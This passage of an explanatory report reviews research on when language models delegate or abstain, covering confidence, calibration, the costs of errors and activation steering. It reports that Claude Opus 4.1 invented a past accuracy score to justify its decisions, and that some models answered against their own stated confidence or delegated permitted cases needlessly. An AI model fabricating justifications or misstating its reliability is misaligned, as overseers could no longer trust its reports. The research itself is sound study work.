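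The correlation with entropy could also arise without any assessment of confidence, because "T" competes with the letters A to D for the next token. Suppose "T" has a probability of 30%. If the model puts the other 70% on one letter, it answers. If it spreads the 70% evenly over the four letters, each gets 17.5%, and the model delegates. Ackerman checked this with a version of the game in which the model first outputs only a decision to answer or delegate, and is shown the question again if it chose to answer. The correlation shrank in the models he selected for this check but generally remained.

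Models changed their baseline answer on nearly 30% of the questions they kept rather than delegated, which is another source of noise. Weaker models changed their answers more often. When Ackerman removed these questions, the advantage of newer and stronger models shrank but did not disappear.

The practical gain from delegation was small. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team did better than both the model alone and the teammate alone on any question set, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team would have scored substantially higher if the better of the two had answered every question.

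Ackerman reran the game for some models with different random seeds, which changed both the questions and the invented history, and found the same pattern. The newest models he tested date from August 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun on models released in 2026. Correlations in his data tended to be higher for newer models, so the correlations for current models may be higher than 0.3 and 0.5.

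### Cues in the question

Surface features often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own correctness or entropy did. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those questions when answering alone.

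*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an earlier interim report on the project, found that Sonnet 3.5 tended to delegate questions whose answer was a person, although its baseline accuracy on them was about average. The model also used question length, which was unrelated to its accuracy. The experimenters then showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the history from Sonnet's prompt, with Sonnet's own results added, and asked whether Sonnet would get each new question right. Gemini's guesses helped predict what Sonnet delegated, although Gemini had no access to Sonnet's internal state. Sonnet's baseline correctness still predicted its decisions after all these controls, but Grok 3's baseline correctness did not quite predict its decisions on the same questions.

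Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes an experiment by Rhodes and Castel in which people were more confident that they would remember words printed in a larger font. A tester who didn't know about the font might think that the participants were basing their confidence on their memories.

In most of Ackerman's comparisons, the confidence models stated when asked directly depended more on surface features, and less on baseline entropy, than their decisions in the game did. Models' sense of difficulty can itself be poor. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They could pick out the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their own success.

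A model's explanations also don't establish whether it delegated because it was uncertain. When Ackerman's prompt left room for comment, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its choice by citing its own past score, which it gave as 22% when it delegated one question and 64% when it kept another. The prompt contained no such score, so the model had apparently invented a figure to fit each decision.

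Some of the remaining correlation may come from difficulty that all models share. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the model's internal activations as it read the question. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, classifiers that used a different model's activations usually predicted the first model's success about as well. This seems to be because the models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the mathematical ones.

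When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly found that, after training on the task, Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama3-70B itself did.

Ackerman's controls do not include other models' results on each question. A tester could add these by running several models on the same questions and checking whether delegation still predicts a model's errors after controlling for the others' results. The answer matters less to a lender than to a researcher studying introspection, because a model that delegates only the loan files that are hard for every model still catches errors. But that model will keep the files that it alone gets wrong, and a second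 model could have flagged the hard files just as well.

### Adding an "Unknown" option

Offering a model the option to abstain can itself change how often it abstains. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models 1,000 logic problems in which a statement was true or false given a set of premises. Half the statements were true. They also used 2,000 four-option questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logic. Each model answered every question twice, once with the normal options and once with "Unknown" added. Questions that a model declined were not passed to anyone else.

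The main experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On the true-or-false problems, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy over all problems fell 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to about 60%. On the four-option questions, accuracy fell 1.2 points.

Ling and colleagues then reran the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model can solve a share α of these problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is α + (1 − α)/2, so an accuracy of 66% means α is 32%. They conclude that about a third of the abstentions were on problems the models could solve.

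This estimate assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. The same 66% would result if the models had a 66% chance of being right on each of these problems. In that case, the models couldn't reliably solve any of the problems, and a lender with a delegation threshold of 75% would want a reviewer to handle them all.

The fall in overall accuracy also overstates the harm, because it counts every abstention as an error. The models were right on about 91% of the problems they still answered, up from 79%. Judging from the reruns, they abstained on roughly 60% of the problems they would have got wrong and just under 30% of those they would have got right. Their abstentions were therefore informative about their errors, with a d′ of about 0.8, slightly below model A's.

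The most extreme result shows why the rerun is necessary. On FLD, the harder of the two logic collections, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of the problems, although it had got 61.9% right without that option. When it had to answer the problems it had marked "Unknown", it got only 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So it had mostly chosen "Unknown" on problems it couldn't solve. This weakens Ling and colleagues' claim that the 69.4% rate is the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty.

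A comparison across question types supports their case better. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, GPT-5.4-nano got 50.6% right. With lucky guesses discounted, it lacked the answer to about two thirds of LogiQA and about three quarters of FLD. Yet it chose "Unknown" on only 5.6% of LogiQA, compared with 69% of FLD. The difference in missing answers is far too small to explain that gap, so something about the type of question must have had a large effect.

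The label of the abstention option mattered little. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the share of abstentions changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues infer that the extra option triggers abstention whatever its label means. But that output would also fit a model that was uncertain and had no other way to express it.

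It is less clear what the models' uncertainty was about. Both logic collections originally have a third label, "Unknown", for statements that the premises neither prove nor disprove. In a separate test, the models chose it for 85.1% of such statements. When the models were asked why they had abstained on statements that the premises did prove or disprove, the reason they gave in at least 94.6% of cases was that the problem had no answer. A model that picks "Unknown" may therefore be making a mistaken claim about the premises. A loan model would make the same kind of mistake if it reported that a complete file lacked the applicant's income.

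An "Unknown" option therefore needs the same baseline run as an offer to delegate. "Send to a reviewer" is the safer wording because it doesn't imply anything about whether the case has an answer. The same option had very different effects on two kinds of question, so a rate from one kind should not be applied to another.

### Asking for permission

A model may also delegate a decision because it lacks the authority to make it. Suppose a user tells a model to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. The model may identify a file as a generated thumbnail with complete confidence and still need permission to delete it permanently. If it can move the file to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days, it probably doesn't need permission.

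*DelegationBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, contains 156 scenarios of this kind. The model sees an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and chooses one of four responses: act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. Asking for information is appropriate when, for example, the user wants to archive "the final report" and two files have that name. Most studies of abstention would group the last three responses together.

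The difference between lacking authority and being uncertain matters for calibration. If a lender requires a loan officer's signature on every loan above $20,000, a model that is 99% sure about a $30,000 application should still hand it over. A delegation test would count this as unnecessary if the model's decision was right. A model that is 55% sure about a $5,000 application has the authority to decide but should hand it over because it may well be wrong. If the officer replies "go ahead" without reading either file, the reply meets the signature requirement for the large loan but doesn't make the model's decision on the small one any more likely to be right.

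When permission was the only obstacle, the models usually acted once they had approval. In a follow-up with simulated tools, the experimenter answered the models' questions with a fixed "yes", and the models acted after 117 of 120 simple permission questions.

DelegationBench also shows that whether a model asks for permission can change while its chance of error stays the same. It includes 12 pairs of scenarios in which the context and the proposed action are identical, but the user asks for the action in only one. In one pair, the user asks the model either to move a meeting to 3 p.m. or only to check the calendar for conflicts, and moving the meeting is equally easy in both cases. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the share of runs in which a model acted fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user had not asked for the action. These refusals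 to act therefore do not indicate low confidence.

The benchmark's correct answers come from the opinions of three computer-science students. All three labelled every scenario, and at least two of them agreed on 149. The majority favoured acting in 69 scenarios and asking for permission in 71. The students' agreement was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The benchmark does not establish whether a model would have made a mistake, so it cannot measure an error capture rate.

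Even agreement with these labels can come from surface cues. A simple rule based on risky words and on phrases suggesting missing information agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. The developer wrote this rule after seeing the scenarios, to show the score's weakness. In the 48 matched pairs, whose two versions differ in one intended respect, the rule changed its decision in only 9, while the models responded to the change in 22 to 34.

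A tester who wants to measure only calibration can state in the prompt that the model has the authority to decide every case. Three of the models followed written rules about permission with at least 97% balanced accuracy, so they should be able to follow such a statement.

### Controls for a delegation test

The order in which a model answers and decides whether to delegate affects what a test measures. If a single prompt offers both options, the token for delegating competes with the possible answers, as in the main version of Ackerman's game. If the model answers first, it may treat its own answer as evidence when deciding whether to keep it. Deciding first avoids both problems, but the model may not have worked on the case yet. A tester can run at least two of these arrangements and check whether the model delegates the same cases in each. The tester also needs to measure confidence separately,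 before the offer to delegate appears, so that the offer cannot influence it, as in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues.

Tests of delegation also need to control for who receives the case, because models respond to the recipient's identity as well as its accuracy. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. In a second experiment, the models saw ten past predictions from each, with the outcomes, and placed a $100 bet on one of them. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the more accurate one in half of the trials. If the models had bet on accuracy alone, they would have chosen the human and the algorithm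 equally often, but they chose the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance.

Bo and colleagues collected these data in mid-2024, and newer models may have different preferences, but the same method can test them. The tester describes the recipient in two ways, such as "loan officer" and "second model", while keeping its record the same. If the delegation rate changes, the description has affected the decision. Leaving the recipient out does not solve the problem, because when Ackerman replaced the teammate with an option to pass (with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one), the decisions depended more on how hard the questions would seem to people.

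Neutral wording is hard to guarantee with a single prompt. DelegationBench gave each model 48 scenarios in five formats meant to be equivalent. Across formats, the share of runs in which the model acted shifted by up to 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Varying the order of the four options brought every model's choices closer to the students' votes, though the gain for Gemini 3.6 Flash was close to zero. *Nudgeability* (2026) found that inserting a phrase of doubt rather than confidence into a model's reasoning raised delegation by a median of 20.6 points. The increase was only weakly related to which problems the model could solve.

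The task should also resemble the intended use. All ten models in DelegationBench asked the user less often when they had to carry out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of runs when judging and 4.2% when using tools. The tool version also did not show the proposed action or mention permission, so the cause of the drop is unknown.

Repeated runs show how much of a decision is chance. DelegationBench ran every scenario five times, and the share of scenarios on which a model made the same choice every time ranged from 52.6% for Qwen 3.6 27B to 93.6% for Opus 4.8. A model that delegates a scenario half the time would make the same choice in all five runs only one time in 16.

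However, consistency does not show that a decision follows the model's confidence. When Ling and colleagues repeated their test three times, the models chose "Unknown" every time on 66.1% of the problems they had withheld, compared with about 8% expected from independent draws. An effect of wording can be as repeatable as real doubt. A tester who has ten runs per application will therefore learn more from two runs under each of five wordings than from ten runs under one.

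## How models weigh the cost of an error against the cost of a review

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separate overconfidence from a low delegation threshold by telling the model how often predictions on similar cases are right.

### Where models draw the line

Besides judging loan applications, the models predicted whether hotel guests would keep or cancel a booking, whether crowd-workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user had rated higher. The right answer was always what the people in the records had done. There were eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral.

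The prompt includes a signal, which is a sentence describing a pattern found in the same data by a decision tree (a simple program that sorts cases into groups by their features). For example, the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, so a model that predicts approval for this group should be right about 91% of the time. The model first makes a prediction with one sentence of reasoning, then decides in a second turn whether to act or escalate. The basic prompt does not mention costs.

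DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran 250 scenarios per condition, plotted the share of cases each model delegated against the accuracy of its predictions, and fitted a straight line. They define a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% delegation. For example, if a model delegates 70% of cases when accuracy is 60% and 30% when accuracy is 90%, its threshold is 75%.

The right-hand column below comes from applying the cost rule in reverse. For each threshold, it shows how many reviews an error would have to cost for that threshold to be the best one.

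| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line is still above 50% when accuracy reaches 100%. Such a model would delegate most cases even if its predictions were certain to be right.

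None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompt gave no costs. But a lender for whom an error costs as much as four reviews would lose money with most of these models. GPT-5-mini, for example, would decide too many applications itself, and Llama 4 Maverick would delegate too many.

The lender couldn't have predicted a model's threshold from its size or maker. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points above the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's is 38 points below the smaller GPT-5-nano's. Models also vary in how willing they are to delegate. Half of the models delegated most cases even at an accuracy of about 90%, whereas some of Ackerman's models hesitated to pass a question to a teammate with a perfect record.

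A model's threshold doesn't show how strongly the model responds to accuracy. All eight models delegated less overall as accuracy rose, but several of the curves went up and down, and a straight line smooths this out. If a model's delegation rate hardly changes with accuracy, a small shift in the whole curve can move its threshold by tens of points. A lender would do better to look at the delegation rate at each level of accuracy than to rely on the threshold.

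As a check, six of the models also predicted which group of people an autonomous car should save in an accident. They delegated 68% to 100% of these cases, and the signal made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju read this as proper uncertainty about questions that have no right answer. The models may also have treated the choice as one a person ought to make, in which case delegating would reflect who has the authority to decide rather than how confident the models were.

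### Inferring what a model believes about its accuracy

Without the signal, a model has to rely on its own estimate of how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal, recorded how often each model delegated, and found the accuracy at which it had delegated at the same rate with the signal. They treat that accuracy as the model's estimate of how often it is right. With the signal, the model in the example above delegates 40% of cases when accuracy is 82.5%. If it also delegates 40% without the signal, it is behaving as though it were right 82.5% of the time. If it is actually right 75% of the time, it is overconfident by 7.5 percentage points.

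By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual accuracies were all between 75% and 80%. Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 4 Maverick and both Mistral models were overconfident in 75–92% of conditions. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most conditions.

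A model can look well calibrated on average and still badly misjudge its accuracy on some groups of cases. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some groups of loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some groups of Wikipedia comments. A lender who relied on the average would not expect the many unnecessary reviews that the underestimates cause.

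A model's confidence was largely unrelated to its threshold for delegating. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as though it were almost always right, yet it delegated readily. GPT-5-mini was underconfident in most conditions but still kept cases even when its accuracy was low. Mixtral already delegates more than most lenders would want, and correcting its overconfidence without changing its threshold would make it delegate even more.

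The inference assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without the signal. This may be false, because stating how often predictions succeed is also a reminder that they can fail. A model that delegates less without this reminder would appear overconfident even if its estimate of its own accuracy had not changed. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimate from models' medical decisions how heavily each model weighs errors and deferrals. They re-estimate these weights after giving the model the true probability of disease, rather than assuming they stay the same.

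Sampling error also affects the self-estimates. A delegation rate near 50% from 250 scenarios has a standard error of about 3 points. For a model whose rate falls by only 3 points for every 10 points of accuracy, that means an error of about 10 points in the self-estimate, so individual gaps deserve caution. But random error should push estimates up about as often as down, so it doesn't easily explain why two thirds of them were too high.

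### Telling the model what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes it best to escalate when accuracy is below 75%. They counted a decision as right if the model escalated a case from a group with accuracy below 75% or kept one from a group above it. With the signal present in every condition, they also tested the effect of reasoning by switching on Qwen3.5-9B's extended thinking and raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from minimal to medium.

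| Cost-optimal decisions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither thinking nor stating the costs did much alone, but together they added 16.8 points. Thinking without the costs made the model's predictions more accurate but also made it delegate less, so it kept too many cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that thinking lets the model work with the costs, and the costs give it a reason to delegate. GPT-5-mini fits this account less well. Stating the costs added 11.1 points, reasoning added 8.5, and the two together added 22.4, only slightly more than the sum. Stating the costs may have helped on its own because even the model's lowest setting involves some reasoning. The conditions with thinking used only 50 scenarios each, so small differences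 between them mean little.

Because the basic prompt did not state any costs, the 62.0% and 64.7% reflect how well each model's default behavior happened to suit a lender with these costs, rather than a failure to weigh them.

The score also doesn't depend on whether an individual prediction was right. In a group with 80% accuracy, the score treats keeping as the right choice for every case, including the 20% that the model gets wrong. If a model could identify those errors and delegate only them, the lender would pay for one review per error instead of losing the price of four, yet the score would count each of these delegations as a mistake. A high score therefore shows that a model can compare a given accuracy with a threshold, but not that it can identify which of its predictions are wrong.

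### Training a model to do the calculation

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, gave the highest scores. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on responses that follow a fixed template: subtract the accuracy given in the signal from 100% to get the error rate, multiply this by the cost of an error, and escalate if the result exceeds 1. For a loan with a stated accuracy of 91% and an error cost of 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model does not escalate the case.

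The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, with error costs from 2 to 50 reviews. The trained model then made between 98.3% and 100% of decisions correctly on every dataset, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. It also handled changes in how the prompt described the costs. It had learned a general procedure rather than memorising what to do with each kind of case.

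But the procedure needs an accuracy figure to start from. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84% on the two datasets they tested. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates what was left. With an invented accuracy in that range, following the template means escalating every case if an error costs 8 reviews or more and keeping virtually every case if it costs 4 or less. The decision then depends almost entirely on the cost rather than the case. This works well when the cost is very high or very low, because nearly all cases call for the same decision. At a cost of 4 reviews, where the accuracy of each group matters, the model was right only 48–68% of the time.

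The training therefore taught the model to calculate with an accuracy it was given, not to estimate its own chance of being right. A lender with a reliable accuracy figure for each group of applications could apply the same rule in a spreadsheet. Without that figure, the lender would get calculations that look confident but use a made-up number.

Training a model to apply a threshold to its own knowledge seems to be harder. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to answer factual questions only when its chance of being right exceeded a threshold in the prompt. The training used thresholds of 50% and 90%, with targets based on the probability the untrained model assigned to its own answers being true. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers.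 At 75% it answered only 1%, but this rose to over 93% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words.

A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered less as the threshold rose, but at 75% it still scored no better than a model that never answers. Qwen2.5-7B did beat that baseline after the original training. These results show that such training is less reliable than training on a supplied accuracy, which is almost perfectly reliable. They don't show that it can't work, because Moon used only one training recipe.

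### Penalties for wrong answers

Wang and colleagues did not supply an accuracy. In their test, RiskEval, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. No one else takes the questions that a model declines. If the model is right with probability c, its expected score for answering is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ.

This is at least zero when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

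The model should therefore answer if its confidence is at least 50% when the penalty is 1, 75% when it is 3, and about 91% when it is 10. This rule is equivalent to the lender's. Compared with a right answer, abstaining scores 1 point less and a wrong answer scores 1 + λ points less, where λ is the penalty, so a penalty of 3 corresponds to an error that costs the lender four times as much as a review.

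Wang and colleagues tested ten models on the very hard expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They gave each model the scoring rule and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence in a single reply, with "ABSTAIN" as the alternative. The prompt included the penalty but not the threshold that follows from it.

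The models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0 to 100, and Wang and colleagues report that models "almost never abstain" even under extreme penalties. Stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often each decision to answer or abstain matched the one implied by the model's stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's decisions on GPQA Diamond matched only 0.5% of the time. Its average confidence was about 68%, so it should have abstained on nearly every question, but it answered nearly all of them. On HLE, its decisions matched 19% of the time. Its confidence implied that it should almost always abstain there too, so it seems to have withheld roughly a fifth of its answers, which is still far too few.

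As a result, the scores fell sharply. To compare scores across penalties, Wang and colleagues divide them by 1 + λ, so a score of −0.5 at a penalty of 100 means a loss of about 50 points per question. The table gives average scores on HLE at penalties of 10 or more for the three models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested. The right-hand column shows what each model would have scored under a simple rule that withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold.

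| Model | Actual score | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.84 | −0.19 |

All ten models scored below 0 on HLE, worse than if they had abstained on every question. Applying the rule improved every score but raised none above 0. GPT-5-nano came closest because it was the least confident, so the rule withheld nearly all of its answers. Llama 4 Maverick stated an average confidence of 77% on questions that it almost always got wrong, and enough of its wrong answers passed even a strict threshold to keep its score below 0. These models therefore did not act on their stated confidence, and that confidence was also too high.

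The rule can also lower the score of an underconfident model. GPT-5-nano got nearly all of the school mathematics problems right, but its average confidence was 81%. Withholding its less confident answers lowered its average score slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had simply not understood what to do by adding an instruction to abstain when their stated confidence was too low. Abstention rates and scores barely changed.

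### Why stated costs changed behaviour in one study but not the other

A model's threshold for delegating or abstaining in one set-up is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. When no costs were mentioned, GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick delegated most cases on which they were right about 90% of the time. Yet both answered most of an exam on which they were nearly always wrong, despite penalties of up to 100 points. GPT-5-mini made better decisions once DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated the cost of an error, but hardly responded when Wang and colleagues raised the penalty.

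The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results cannot show which difference matters. Other experiments have varied some of these factors separately.

The most obvious difference is that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's models were given an accuracy, while Wang and colleagues' models had to estimate their own. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested the effect of removing this step. They gave models from 2024 multiple-choice science questions under a rule by which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6–42% of the questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble among four options, where the odds are obvious, refusals rose to 93–99%. The models could evidently reason about penalties, but mostly didn't while answering a question.

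Moon found a similar gap in newer models. Moon showed each model its own answer to a factual question, along with the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it under a certain probability threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when these models had to judge for themselves how likely their answers were to be correct, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively. Even when given the probability, twelve versions of smaller models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, averaged only 0.04 on the same scale.

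DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also asked for the decision in a separate turn, after the prediction, whereas Wang and colleagues asked for everything in one reply. Wu and colleagues compared these two approaches on the science questions, giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting 8 for a wrong one. When a single prompt listed the steps (answer, estimate confidence, weigh the expected score), the six models averaged −3.43 points per question, about the same as without the list. When each step had its own prompt, they averaged −1.31, and GPT-4o improved from −3.21 to −0.05. Still, no model scored better than it would have by refusing every question, and separating the steps slightly lowered scores when penalties were small and the models should have answered everything.

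More reasoning helped both of the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested with stated costs. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found the same in their study of emergency medicine, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. Their models read 1,248 case descriptions and recommended for or against emergency care. The prompt stated how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary hospital visit, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. At 10:1, a model should refer any patient whose probability of an emergency is above one in eleven. The researchers asked each model for this probability in a separate conversation and calculated which ratio best explained its recommendations.

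GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated cost ratios closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratios with reasoning turned down or off, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. Stated costs can therefore influence a model that has to estimate the probability for itself. But here the probability concerns the patient, not the model's own reliability, and the model decides whether to refer the patient to hospital rather than handing that decision to someone else.

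Reasoning can't be the whole explanation either, because two of the ten models in RiskEval reason at length before answering. On HLE at high penalties, DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking version acted in line with its stated confidence only 12% of the time, less often than the ordinary version. Giving a model the option to defer also doesn't guarantee that it weighs the costs correctly. In the study by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer, and the prompt stated the cost of each kind of error and of deferring. All the models, including GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, had trouble adopting the stated costs.

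The value and wording of the option to abstain may matter more than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. RiskEval gives no points for abstaining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered 0.4 points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model should answer only when it is at least 70% likely to be right. The prompt also asked for a confidence rating and urged the model to be truthful and humble. GPT-5-mini then declined 44% of questions about obscure facts, compared with 3% under a plain prompt. It withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Zong and colleagues identify the reward for abstaining as the most influential part of the prompt.

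GPT-5-mini still did not apply a threshold carefully. It was right on only 64.5% of the questions it answered, when each answer should have had at least a 70% chance of being right. When the prompt had no payoffs and only asked the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it declined even more questions, 71%.

Moon's main experiment most clearly separates the effect of wording from the effect of stakes. In the twelve smaller models, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. Without it, the models abstained about five points less at the higher threshold, although the rule calls for more abstention. Some models also declined questions at a lower threshold but answered them at a higher one, which no consistent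 estimate of their own accuracy could justify. With the line, almost every model abstained on nearly every question, so the rate had little room to rise. But it also stayed nearly flat in models that abstained on only about half of the questions.

If a model delegates more applications after a lender changes the prompt, that does not show that it is taking the costs into account. The simplest test is to change only the stated cost of an error, for example from 2 reviews to 4 and then 20. The delegation rate should rise with the cost, and the model should still delegate at 20 every application it delegated at 4.

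The studies also differ in what happens to a case the model gives up. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's models were told that a person would decide it, whereas in RiskEval the question went unanswered. A model may be more likely to give up a case when someone else will handle it, but none of these experiments varies who receives the case while keeping the questions and costs the same.

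## Why models keep cases they get wrong

A model may keep a loan application that it gets wrong for at least four reasons. It may have no internal signal of error, meaning that nothing in its computation distinguishes this application from the ones it gets right. It may have a signal but not use it when deciding whether to delegate. It may use the signal but require too little confidence to keep a case. Or training may have given it a habit of answering regardless of its confidence.

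Each fault would leave different evidence. If a model has no signal, no measure of its confidence will separate its right answers from its wrong ones, even if the tester reads its internal activations. If the signal exists but the model ignores it, a simple rule that uses the signal will find errors better than the model's own choices do. If the threshold is too low, the model will delegate the cases it is least confident about first but stop too early. To find a trained habit, the tester has to compare versions of the same model from before and after the training. A habit can also cause another fault, since training could lower the model's threshold or teach it to ignore its confidence.

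### Steering a model's confidence

Kumaran and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They turned 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next-80B in several phases. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it abstained only 4% of the time, so the results may not apply to models that rarely abstain.

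In Phase 1, the models had to answer every question, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option. In Phase 2, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain, and nobody else answered the questions a model declined. When GPT-4o's confidence was ten points higher in Phase 1, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain in Phase 2.

Such a correlation doesn't prove that confidence causes the choice, so in Phase 3 the researchers changed the confidence itself. They used activation steering, the technique with which Dong and colleagues made models more willing to call a tool. It requires access to a model's activations, so they applied it only to Gemma. They built the steering vector in four steps:

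1. They recorded Gemma's activations at the last token of the prompt, with the option to abstain present. They kept only questions that Gemma answered correctly, so that the vector would not simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.
2. For each question, they took the probability of the most likely real option and subtracted the probability of abstaining.
3. They chose 25 questions from the 75 with the largest differences and 25 from the 75 with the smallest, balancing the option numbers Gemma had picked. Gemma's average confidence was 0.64 in the first group and 0.29 in the second.
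4. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one.

They then added this vector to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. They scaled the vector to between 1.5% and 6% of the size of the activations. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

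Something inside Gemma that varies with its confidence therefore controls whether it abstains, but it is less certain that this is confidence alone. Gemma picks whichever option has the highest probability, so a large difference in step 2 means, by definition, that Gemma was far from abstaining. The vector may partly represent a tendency to choose option 5, the option to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how Gemma acts on a given level of confidence. But a shift of probability away from option 5 is almost the same as abstaining less. The Phase 1 results don't have this problem, because the researchers measured confidence before Gemma could abstain.

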